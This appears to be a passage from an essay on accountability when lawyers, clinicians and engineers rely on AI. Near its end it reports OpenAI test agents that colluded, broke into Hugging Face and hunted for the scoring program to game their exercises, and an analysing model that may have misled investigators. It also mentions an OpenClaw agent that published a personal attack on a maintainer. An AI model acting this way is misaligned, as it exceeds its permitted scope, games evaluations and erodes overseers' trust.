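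A lawyer who relied on AI can sometimes read the cases afterwards and answer for the argument then, but this did not work in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, recounts that the defendants told the court in January that the other side's brief contained invented quotations and legal claims. The plaintiffs' lawyers admitted that they had revised it with an AI tool without checking the citations, and filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Lawyers who had built the argument themselves would probably have seen that the descriptions mattered more than the quotation marks.

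In April 2026 a senior prosecutor in England decided to continue prosecuting a boy for something he had allegedly done when he was 11. Her written record of that decision cited a nonexistent judgment three times. The Guardian understands that the judgment came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026). She said she had meant a different, real decision from 15 years earlier, according to the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес's *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), which also draws on the Guardian. Two High Court judges called her explanation unsatisfactory. They also held that the mistake did not affect the outcome, as Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*.

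That ruling makes the case harder to interpret. The prosecutor may have had sound reasons of her own and added the citation for support, in which case she left only a small part of the work to AI. Even so, the record is meant to explain her decision to the boy and his lawyers, and part of that explanation was made up.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court cases in which someone relied on material invented by AI. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Eleven months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) had put the total at 712. Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, though Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers. With some exceptions, Charlotin includes a case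 only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on invented material, so the database omits any that courts missed.

Invented citations now seem to be declining. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, and he does not regard invented citations as a major problem.

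He may well be right about the citations, but the falling numbers are poor evidence that lawyers have gone back to reading the cases. An invented case shows that a lawyer did not check, and better models invent fewer cases even when lawyers still do not check. Hicks describes mistakes that are harder to spot, such as citing a real case for something it does not say, or conceding a point that the client did not need to give up. Nobody knows how many lawyers now file flawless briefs that they have not thought through, but those who do are no better able to answer a judge's follow-up question than Mata's lawyers were.

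### How much of this is new?

One way to find out what machine learning contributes is to replace the learned model with written rules or a human assistant and see whether the operator can now answer for the decision. The caseworker still cannot, because the problem in her office came from dividing by 26. A company can keep a paper questionnaire as secret as COMPAS. Recruiters left applications unread when they came by post, and lawyers signed junior colleagues' briefs without reading them.

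Only the commander would have been better off with a system that followed written rules. An engineer could have traced which rules applied to the man with the long object, even if it took a week. So of these five causes, only the opacity of learned models is specific to machine learning, though Wood and Rebera note that small learned models may be transparent.

AI can still make the older causes worse. A junior colleague who wrote a brief had usually read the cases, and the lawyer who signed it could ask her about them. A chatbot can write a brief in minutes without anyone having read the cases.

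Joan Llorca Albareda, a philosopher at the University of Granada, thinks even less about AI's responsibility gap is new. Da Silva observes that philosophers also debate responsibility gaps for governments, companies and other groups, and Llorca Albareda argues in *Uncovering the gap* (2025) that the gap people attribute to AI is one of these group problems. His extended abstract, also called *Uncovering the Gap* (2024), sets out the argument step by step, starting from control. People speak of a gap because no human agent seems to have had enough control over what the AI did. Whether any human did depends on what kind of agent the AI is, and he considers three views.

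On one view, AI is a moral agent that can bear responsibility. Humans and machines then act together as a group, and the group can be responsible, as many people think a company can. On a second view, AI is a moral agent but cannot bear responsibility. On a third, it is neither a moral agent nor able to bear responsibility. He argues that the second and third views leave responsibility only with the many humans who contributed to the result, which is the problem of many hands. He concludes that philosophers already had a name for the difficulty in either case. He does allow that AI adds something, because people now have to take responsibility for huge databases and for the criteria used in training, and AI systems are more numerous and widespread than earlier technologies.

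This may work for culpability, which depends on control, but it does not explain why the commander cannot answer. In a true case of many hands, each person knows part of the explanation, and someone could in theory collect the parts. But nobody knows the missing part of the explanation for a learned model's output.

The difference is clearest when only one person is involved. Suppose a biologist photographs nests, labels the pictures herself, trains a model on them and uses it to choose which nests to protect. A colleague asks why the model passed over a nest by the river, and she has no idea. No one else had a real part in the decision, and the people who wrote her software could not explain it either. Calling her and the model a group would not help, because no member of the group can give the reason. Llorca Albareda's point about training criteria comes closest to an answer, but the criteria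 explain how the model came to be as it is, not why it passed over that nest. His argument also leaves out the lawyer working alone who never read the cases.

### How the causes feed each other

These causes are easy to separate in invented examples but mix in real organisations. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) tried to work out how they mix. They first analysed 15 academic papers on AI and unaccountability, selected from 472 search results. Then they went back to 27 interviews they had conducted for a wider project on AI accountability, with 13 people in technical jobs such as AI engineer, seven legal experts and seven people who worked on the social side of AI. They sorted 315 passages from the papers and 248 from the interviews into themes, and identified 20 conditions that can prevent accountability, in nine groups.

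They follow the political scientist Mark Bovens in using "accountability" to include facing consequences as well as answering why-questions, so some of their conditions concern punishment. One engineering manager pointed out that nobody can put an algorithm in jail, but a person can still explain what she did with one.

They also divide the problem of many hands into four kinds. Responsibility can spread within an organisation or between organisations, and powerful companies can shield themselves from the rules. Responsibility can also spread through AI systems, when models train on other models' output or an AI agent starts other agents to do parts of its task. This last kind makes it less safe to assume that someone could always collect the pieces of an explanation, because some of the contributors are no longer people.

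Nguyen and colleagues also looked for statements that one group of conditions produces or strengthens another. They found 13 possible links and kept the eight that at least three passages supported. Long chains of organisations make a system harder to understand, because each company keeps its own secrets and leaves gaps in the documentation. Commercial pressure adds to the secrecy. One computer science professor said a company may even want to hide what it uses AI for. A system that is hard to understand is also harder to supervise, and the people who once understood it move to other jobs. A caseworker whose agency buys its software from a contractor could easily face all these problems at once.

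Academics and practitioners stressed different problems. The opacity of AI systems came up in 54 passages from the papers and only 16 from the interviews. Practitioners' ignorance of the ethical guidelines and standards for their work came up in 20 interview passages and in none of the papers. The researchers warn that these counts do not measure how common each problem is, and a talkative interviewee could account for several passages. The difference still suggests that writers on AI may have paid too little attention to the ordinary reasons people at work are unprepared to explain themselves.

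The researchers tried out their list on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. One OpenClaw agent had published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains a widely used software library, after he rejected its proposed change to the code. Neither the agent's operator nor anyone watching could work out why it had done so, and for more than a week nobody could identify the operator. The researchers acknowledge that they picked an unusually autonomous system, which may have raised the score. Several of the 17 also rest partly on a software licence that disclaims liability, which is common in ordinary software.

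The paper says that nobody can achieve accountability under the conditions it describes, however hard they try, but its discussion suggests that most of these conditions could be changed. An organisation can deal with confusion among its own staff by deciding clearly who is responsible for what. New rules or incentives could remove most of the other obstacles, though companies that benefit from those obstacles will resist. The only conditions that no arrangement can change are the ones that exist because a machine cannot feel punishment or remorse. These matter to someone who wants to punish the machine, but the claimant whose payment fell only needs a person who can find out why.

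## What happens to clinicians?

Doctors explain their decisions to patients, colleagues and, if something goes wrong, investigators. These people ask at different times and for different purposes, so a doctor who relied on an AI program may be able to answer one of them well but have very little to tell another.

### Before the patient consents

The patient with the flagged scan has to decide whether to have a biopsy. He may ask what looks suspicious, what else it could be and what would happen if he waited. The doctor cannot answer the first question if she sees nothing suspicious herself. She can still describe the biopsy and its risks, tell him how often the program raises false alarms, and offer to repeat the scan in three months.

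An unexplained output may be enough for informed consent. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on whether doctors need AI tools that can be explained, and found no consensus. They doubt that an opaque tool undermines informed consent, and compare its output to a diagnosis of idiopathic illness, which has no known cause. Patients agree to treatment for such illnesses because they understand what the treatment may do. The comparison works less well when a patient asks what looks suspicious. A doctor who calls an illness idiopathic can usually list the causes she ruled out, and the patient can question that list, but a bare score doesn't give her one.

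Blackman and Veerapen also argue that a doctor can compare her patient with the people whose data trained the program. She could then tell him whether the program is likely to work for someone of his age and background, if somebody gives her the information. That information may become harder to get in the United States. From 28 December 2026, a federal rule will no longer require certified health record systems to disclose how predictive tools were built and how well they perform, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

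A program that recommends treatments can also hide what it counts as a good result. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the person-centred, doctor-patient relationship* (Sauerbrei, Kerasidou and colleagues, 2023) discusses a paper that criticises IBM's Watson for ranking cancer treatments by how long patients survived free of disease. A patient might prefer a shorter life with fewer side effects. A doctor who tells him only that a treatment ranked first leaves out that choice. But she can find out what the ranking is based on without understanding the model, and ask him what he wants.

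Developers can restore part of the missing answer with a post hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. Susanto, Lyell and colleagues (2026), in *Designing AI tools to advance health equity*, cite research on programs that estimate the risk of a blood clot in the lung. Showing doctors which risk factors had raised a patient's score helped them interpret it and explain it to the patient. Such explanations also make doctors more likely to follow an AI's advice, which is an improvement only when the advice is right. Hur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*, asked 63 doctors how much blood to prepare for operations, before and after they saw an AI's advice. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), they averaged 0.50 with the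 advice alone, 0.61 with a chart of the factors behind it, and 0.73 with the chart and an explanation in clinical language.

Many patients say they want an explanation. Busch and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries for *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*. About 70 percent preferred explainable AI and 73 percent wanted a doctor to lead the decision, even if that meant somewhat less accuracy. Giving up accuracy is easy in a questionnaire, and some of these patients might choose differently if the more accurate system were much better, as Microsoft's was in its test against doctors on difficult cases. Still, the survey is good evidence that concern about explanations is not limited to philosophers.

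Doctors still have a reason to keep quiet about AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for a doctor that differed only in whether they mentioned AI, and for what purpose. People who read that the doctor used AI rated the doctor as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic, even if the AI only did administrative work. People might react better in a conversation, where the doctor can explain how she uses the program. But a doctor who fears this reaction may present the program's result as her own, and then the patient won't know to ask about the AI.

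### At handover

Suppose a doctor on the day shift starts a woman on antibiotics because a program warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The night doctor who takes over asks why, since he needs to know what to watch for and when he can safely stop the antibiotics.

The day doctor can tell the night doctor when the program's alert came, what she found when she examined the patient and which blood tests she has ordered, but she cannot tell him which measurements set off the alert. If the main one was a fast pulse, and the pulse settles by midnight, he has some reason to reconsider. He may also count the same evidence twice, by taking a high white cell count in the notes as confirmation of the alert when the program had already used it.

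Clinicians, too, can lose standing by admitting that they used AI. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 276 practising clinicians rated a fictional doctor's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average was 5.93 when the description did not mention AI, 4.99 when the doctor used generative AI to check his own decision, and 3.79 when he relied mainly on it. People probably judge a colleague they have worked with for years more generously. Even so, the day doctor might prefer to tell her colleague that the patient "looked septic" rather than mention the alert. That gives him a reason she never had, and if he comes across the alert later, it will seem to support her judgement independently.

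### After harm

An investigator wants to know what the doctor did and whether it was reasonable given what she knew then. The investigator can learn much of this from records. The doctor's notes may record what she saw, and the hospital's system may record when the score appeared and when she acted on it. But the investigator may still not know what in the scan led the program to give that score. If the developer has updated the program since, running the scan again may not even produce the same score.

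Investigators also have to decide how much weight to give reasons that a doctor wrote down after seeing the AI's answer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All the doctors had 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Other doctors marked the diagnoses and the evidence given for and against them, without knowing which group each answer came from. The group given the planted errors scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the other group.

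Having to set out their evidence did not protect the doctors in that experiment from bad advice. The score combines diagnosis and evidence, so it cannot be used to tell how many of them wrote a persuasive case for a wrong answer. An investigator should worry most about that possibility. A doctor can sincerely give the white cell count as her reason even though the program suggested the diagnosis and she looked for support afterward.

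A doctor who overrides the program and turns out to be wrong may be judged more harshly for it. Nonalgorithmic describes two studies in which members of the public acted as jurors in an invented malpractice case. In the first, by Bernstein and colleagues (2025), 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. When no AI was involved, 56.3 percent sided with the patient, compared with 72.9 percent when an AI had flagged the bleed. The share fell to 48.8 percent when jurors also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

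The false-alarm rate is a reason to be sceptical of flags in general, but it does not explain why the radiologist thought this brain looked normal. The jurors still seem to have accepted it as a defence. The patient might be less satisfied with it, because he wants to know how the radiologist could have missed his bleed.

In the second study, published in 2026, about 75 percent of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, and 53 percent sided against one who had also read it beforehand. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result gives the radiologist an independent opinion that she can describe and defend, but it takes time, and hospitals often buy these programs to save time. Both studies used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and argue with each other, so the differences between the percentages are more informative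 than the percentages themselves. The studies also measured legal blame, and a juror may find a radiologist liable while thinking she explained herself well.

### Rules that ask for a rationale

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors. In 2024 it adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, which tells doctors to be prepared to explain why they followed an AI's recommendation. Following one without a reason may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. This is close to the idea of moral accountability, because the lack of a reason is itself a problem.

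Under the guidance, doctors who depart from the program's recommendation should record their rationale and be ready to defend it if the patient comes to harm. A doctor who agrees only has to have an answer available if somebody asks. With forty patients to see, she can save some writing by agreeing, and the jury studies give her another motive to do so. It would be better to ask for a sentence of explanation in both cases, at least when the decision is serious.

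The federation asks for the doctor's reasons rather than the program's. A doctor who sees ragged edges on the scan can comply by citing them, even if she knows nothing about the program. If she sees no such sign herself, the program's track record is probably her only rationale, and the guidance does not settle whether that is enough.

In June 2025, the American Medical Association, the largest professional body for American doctors, called for clinical AI tools to explain their outputs in ways that doctors can interpret and act on. Its policy says an independent body, such as a regulator or a medical society, should judge whether a tool does this, because developers have an interest in claiming that it does. The policy also says that explanations cannot replace evidence of safety and effectiveness, such as data from clinical trials. The policy is sensible, but the association can only urge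 developers to follow it.

Newer proposals deal with systems that act without a doctor. In December 2026 the federation called for tighter oversight and accountability for AI tools that diagnose conditions or renew prescriptions, as Landi (2026) reports in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*. Its recommendations would have little effect until state boards adopted them. State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law by the end of July, according to Tanner (2026) in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*.

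In November 2026, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a draft under which a clinician who acts on a wrong AI output is presumed to have met the standard of care, as long as the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. The presumption does not protect the hospital or the developer. It seems fair not to blame a doctor for a mistake she had no way to detect. But she could win her case because she could not tell what the program was doing, and the patient would leave court without an explanation. Another part of the draft would help the patient more, by requiring hospitals to record which version of each tool they run, which patients they use it on, and when a clinician must review or overrule it.

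### Losing the skill to check

The best reason a doctor can give for a decision is often what she saw herself, and she needs practice to stay good at seeing it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether using AI weakens this skill. Four Polish clinics had introduced a program that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctors used it for some examinations but not others.

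The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the program arrived and the three months after. Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so the fall was not due to trainees who had never learned the skill.

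The study was not a randomised trial of exposure to AI, however. The patients before and after were different people, and although the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and sex, other differences may remain. The study also had no comparison group of clinics that carried on without AI over the same months. The doctors were busier in the later period, and tired doctors may miss more. Including the examinations with AI, the clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies in that period, up from 795 in the earlier one. Three months is too short to tell whether the effect would grow, level off or disappear.

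Also, no one asked these doctors to explain anything. A doctor can lose some of her ability to find adenomas and still be able to explain what she finds. When the program draws a box around a growth, she can look at its shape and surface and say why she removed it. She may do this as well as ever, even though she might not have noticed the growth without the box.

The harder case is a patient whose colonoscopy found nothing and who develops cancer two years later. He asks his doctor why she told him that his bowel was clear, and she answers that she looked carefully and saw no growths. If relying on the program has made her worse at spotting growths, she can still give that answer, but it is a poorer reason for having reassured him, and she may not know that her skill has declined. The same is true of a doctor who says she checked the program's result with her own eyes, so lost skill could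 slowly weaken the independent review that the medical rules depend on. The Polish study makes this plausible but did not test it.

### Who can explain an acne prescription?

In October 2026, Utah approved a system from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Adults in Utah pay from $4.99 a month and send photographs of their face and clinical information through an app. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the system chooses only from preapproved skin treatments, does not offer pills and does not cover severe acne. Doctors' supervision loosens in three stages over the year.

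A woman might receive a prescription for a retinoid cream, which often irritates the skin at first, and want to know why she should use it instead of the milder wash that worked for her sister.

If the patient is one of the first 100, a doctor approves her prescription before she receives it. The doctor can explain that the patient's spots are mostly blackheads and that retinoids help to unblock pores. Because the doctor can justify the prescription from the photographs and ordinary medical knowledge, it matters little that the doctor cannot follow the model, provided the doctor really looked. Utah's draft law defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of the specific output for the specific person, before it reaches the patient and with the power to change or reject it. A doctor with too many cases, or too little time or information, does not meet this definition. A doctor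 who only glanced at the photographs before clicking "approve" would still have to work out an answer when the patient called.

In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions on its own and a doctor reviews them daily. A woman who asks in the morning why she was prescribed a cream, before she has bought it, may find that no human has considered her case. By the evening a doctor may be able to help, but the doctor can only give reasons for letting the prescription stand, and sometimes the doctor will have none. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, if each of the 500 patients received one prescription, up to 20 would get something the reviewing doctor would not have chosen, and the honest explanation would be that it was a mistake.

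After that, doctors check only a weekly sample. Most patients will then use a cream that no doctor has considered for them. A doctor on Nolla's team could still open a patient's file on request, look at the photographs and judge whether the cream suits her. The company could explain why it put that cream on the approved list. Together they could give her a decent answer, because acne is well understood and the list limits what the system can do. But someone would have to make time for this, and the doctor would be explaining a choice that no person made. Blackman and Veerapen defend opaque tools as aids to a doctor, but they find the case against letting the tools act alone compelling.

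Nolla's contract with the state deals mainly with control and liability. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring the system and forbids it to use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm. A patient whose skin blisters can therefore make a claim against Nolla. Liability doesn't help the woman with the question about her sister's wash, because she has suffered no harm and needs someone to open her file.

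An answer would be harder to reconstruct in Utah's other main experiment, described in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). A company called Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, including drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. In the first five months, its system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So out of every 100 requests, the doctors would have rejected six or seven that the system recommended renewing. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the state has started an independent review.

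A doctor still authorised every renewal when Tanner wrote about the pilot in November 2026. In April, Utah's medical licensing board had recommended suspending the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. The objection matters for explanation as well as safety. A doctor who prescribed an antidepressant two years ago can say why the patient needed it then, but not why she should still be taking it. That depends on how she has been since, and if nobody has asked her, a doctor who later reads her file will not find the reason.

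## What happens to engineers?

Engineers mostly explain their work to other engineers. Before a change goes into a shared program, a colleague usually reads it and asks why the author did it that way. If the program breaks at night, whoever is on duty may call the author with the same question. AI can leave an engineer without a good answer in two ways. If she trained a model, she may not know why it behaves as it does, and probably nobody else does either. If she shipped code that an AI wrote, any competent programmer could read it, but she may never have worked out why it does what it does.

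### What it takes to understand a program

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers mainly produce their own understanding of a program, which he called its theory, and that the code and documentation are secondary. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that someone with a theory of an activity can explain it, defend it and answer questions about it, as well as do it.

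According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can explain how it relates to the part of the world it deals with. In the Australian welfare system, for example, she could have said that dividing a yearly income by 26 assumes that people earn the same amount every fortnight. She can also justify each part of the program and judge how best to fit a requested change into what is already there.

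Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can carry out. A second team wanted to extend it and had the full code, detailed documentation and advice from the team that wrote it. Even so, several of their proposals made no use of facilities already in the design and would have spoiled it with clumsy additions. The original team saw this at once and suggested simple changes that fitted the design. Naur concluded that people cannot rebuild a program's theory from its documents alone, and that a program dies when the team that has the theory breaks up, even if computers go on running it. When AI writes the code, there may never have been a team that had the theory.

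The engineers who build an AI model can have a theory, in Naur's sense, of the code that trains it. They can say why they chose certain data and how they score the model's answers. But they have no such theory of the trained model itself. They cannot justify its individual weights, and they often cannot predict what else about it will change when they train it further.

### Explaining code that AI wrote

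In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of understanding by having people write programs with and without AI and then answer questions about them. The participants were 34 bachelor's students, 13 master's students, eight researchers and 14 professional developers. Each person did two tasks, such as adding features to the game Snake, with up to 75 minutes for each. They could use any AI tools for one task and none for the other. Straight after each task, they had up to 20 minutes to answer written questions about their code. They could look at the code but couldn't use AI or the web. Some questions were about where the program did something, and others, like those a reviewer might ask, were about why the participant had done it that way.

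AI helped people get much more done. The median score for completeness was 84 out of 100 with it and 35 without it. But the median share of correct answers fell from 100 percent to 87.5 percent. After adjusting for differences such as experience, task and length of code, the researchers estimated that AI made a correct answer about 6 percentage points less likely (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 10.8). That loss is modest given how much more people completed. The effect was clear for open questions, including those about why something happened. Correct answers were also less likely for questions about where something happened, but that difference could have been due to chance.

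The loss also varied a great deal. Bachelor's students lost almost nothing. On the task where AI helped most, writing a set of tests from scratch, the median fell from 100 percent to 67 percent, though only 12 students did it.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared AI-assisted code with both people's own code and unfamiliar code. Each of the 35 participants wrote one short Java program alone, wrote another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs. Participants found 88.5 percent of the errors in their own code, 80 percent in the code they wrote with the chatbot, and 66.9 percent in the code they had never seen. So people who use AI still know their code better than a stranger would. Memory seems to explain part of the difference, since participants said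 they spotted 59 percent of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34 percent in the AI-assisted code.

On average, the chatbot saved participants about ten minutes of programming and added only half a minute to the time they then spent looking for the errors. That trade-off is worthwhile for a single short function, but some participants expected the extra time to grow quickly in larger programs. Ten admitted that they had checked the AI's code only superficially. One of them had stopped as soon as the tests passed and called the rest "a problem for my future self".

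Engineers may understand their code less when a tool does more of the work. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their files directly, while others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent's users worked faster and more accurately, but they did much worse on questions about what their code contained and what parts of it were for. Beginners who used the agent handed in code as accurate as the experts', but understood it less well. A reviewer therefore cannot tell from the quality of the code whether its author could explain it.

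The same problem appears when engineers learn a new tool. Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, ran a randomised trial in which 52 software developers used an unfamiliar Python library (a collection of ready-made code). On a quiz a few minutes later, those who had used an AI assistant scored 17 percent lower, or nearly two letter grades, and they had not finished the coding task significantly faster. Developers who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest, as *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes. Those who asked it questions and engaged with the answers learned more. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, so perhaps the more curious ones asked more questions and would have learned more anyway.

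Some studies have found no loss. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues in which 21 participants understood code about equally well with and without AI, though some did well only with it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which covered general study rather than code, students who had used AI did better on a test taken without it, and part of the gain remained a week later.

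*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for other developers to change. Of the 151 participants, 95 percent were professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java program, with or without AI, and others then extended the result without AI. The second group found the AI-assisted code no harder to change. Naur may therefore have been too pessimistic, at least about small changes, since a competent newcomer could learn enough from the code to work on it.

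The researchers did not ask the original authors to explain anything, but the result is still encouraging. If an author cannot explain her AI-written code, someone else can probably read it and work out what it does and whether that makes sense. Nobody can yet do this for most of what a trained model does. But someone else's explanation of the code would not tell a reviewer what the author had been thinking, if she had thought about it at all.

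### Comprehension debt

Some programmers call this missing understanding "comprehension debt", a term Jason Gorman introduced. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) defines it as the growing gap between what a team knows about its code and what it needs to know to maintain and change that code. The gap causes no trouble while the program runs and the tests pass, but it becomes a problem when someone has to change or explain the code.

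Ahmad studied 621 diaries by 207 students at Karlstad University in Sweden, who spent eight weeks in teams building an app with features such as mood tracking and step counting. Some students accepted AI-written code without knowing why it worked. Some pasted fragments into a chatbot that had no access to the rest of the project, then didn't know enough to adapt its output. Others came to rely on the chatbot instead of working through errors themselves, or added code that seemed to work without checking it. One student who later wanted to change the code struggled to understand even its simplest syntax.

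AI also helped some students reduce the debt when they asked it to explain code they did not understand. One student rewrote whatever the AI produced and made sure it was clear before using it.

Ahmad relied only on the students' diaries and did not test their understanding, so the study cannot show how much of it they lost. Its most useful point is that telling students to check the AI's work is not enough, since checking takes knowledge and students often turn to AI because they lack it.

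Engineers are still expected to answer for such code. Coding agents' terms of service consistently make the user legally responsible for it, but developers feel less ownership the more an agent does by itself, according to research cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026). *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment with 55 novices, also found that those who used AI felt less ownership of their code.

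In interviews for *Beyond the Commit* (2026), developers said that they valued writing their own code and being accountable for it, and that knowing it deeply helps them fix it faster when it fails in use. But feeling responsible for code that an agent wrote does not give an engineer that knowledge.

### A rule about answering questions

LLVM, an open-source project that makes tools for building compilers, requires contributors to be able to explain their work. Anyone can submit a change, and experienced contributors called maintainers review it. Under a policy in place by January 2026, contributors may use any AI tools, but they must read and review the output before asking others to review it, and should be "able to answer questions about their work" during review.

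An earlier draft of the policy relied on the idea that contributors "own" what they submit. The developer who drafted the policy found this too vague and explained the new wording in a request for comments titled *LLVM AI tool policy*. He wrote that nobody should end up telling a reviewer, "I don't know, an LLM did it".

One developer thought the rule was too strict, because an automated tool might safely handle small, routine repairs, and asked for a way to grant exceptions. Others replied that reviewers already had a flood of changes from people who did not understand what they were submitting, and that the project could add exceptions later. Another participant worried that contributors would pass reviewers' questions to a chatbot and post its answers as their own, which would waste more time than admitting they didn't know. There was also some doubt that any rule would work in an open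 project, since LLVM cannot dismiss members of the public who misuse AI the way a company can dismiss employees.

LLVM's policy discourages people from passing reviewers' comments to a chatbot, but does not clearly forbid them to post an AI-written answer they have read. It strongly recommends that they write the description of each change themselves, including its purpose and anything they are unsure about. They must label changes that contain a lot of AI-generated material. AI agents may not act in the project without a human's approval, and nobody may use AI to fix the easy problems set aside for newcomers to learn from.

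LLVM's main reason for the rule is that maintainers' time is valuable. A maintainer who thinks a change breaks the rule can post a standard reply asking the author to justify the change, and moderators can eventually close the discussion. This could keep out people who cannot explain their changes and still not lead anyone to understand more.

For the rule to also improve understanding, people must use AI differently when they expect questions. Oertel and colleagues cite three experiments, each with 172 participants, in which people who offloaded part of a task did worse on a surprise memory test. The loss almost disappeared when participants knew the test was coming, even though they still had to offload. That supports the rule, but the study by Martin-Lopez and colleagues offers less support. By the second task, all its participants knew that questions would follow, yet the effect of AI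 on their answers was not clearly different from the first task. The study was too small to rule out a difference, and participants may have expected questions from the start. A better test of LLVM's rule would compare how well contributors answered reviewers before and after the project adopted it.

### When the builders cannot explain it either

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of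 agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The investigators learned a lot about the agents' aims. Many agents had exercises that nobody could solve in the intended way, and they looked for another way to get a passing score. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had reached their answers, and they hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scoring program, 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task, but this rarely stopped them.

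These figures are less reliable than they look. They rest on what the agents wrote as they worked, which may not show why they acted as they did. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and left much of the analysis to other AI agents, which made mistakes that took time to notice. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They also could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either.

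Even a perfect account of the agents' goals would not explain why training had produced agents that would behave this way. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded that question. One researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed other agents' instructions. An engineer could probably give a good reason for that training. But to find out whether it contributed to the attack, she might have to train a similar model without it and compare the two, because she could not tell from the weights.

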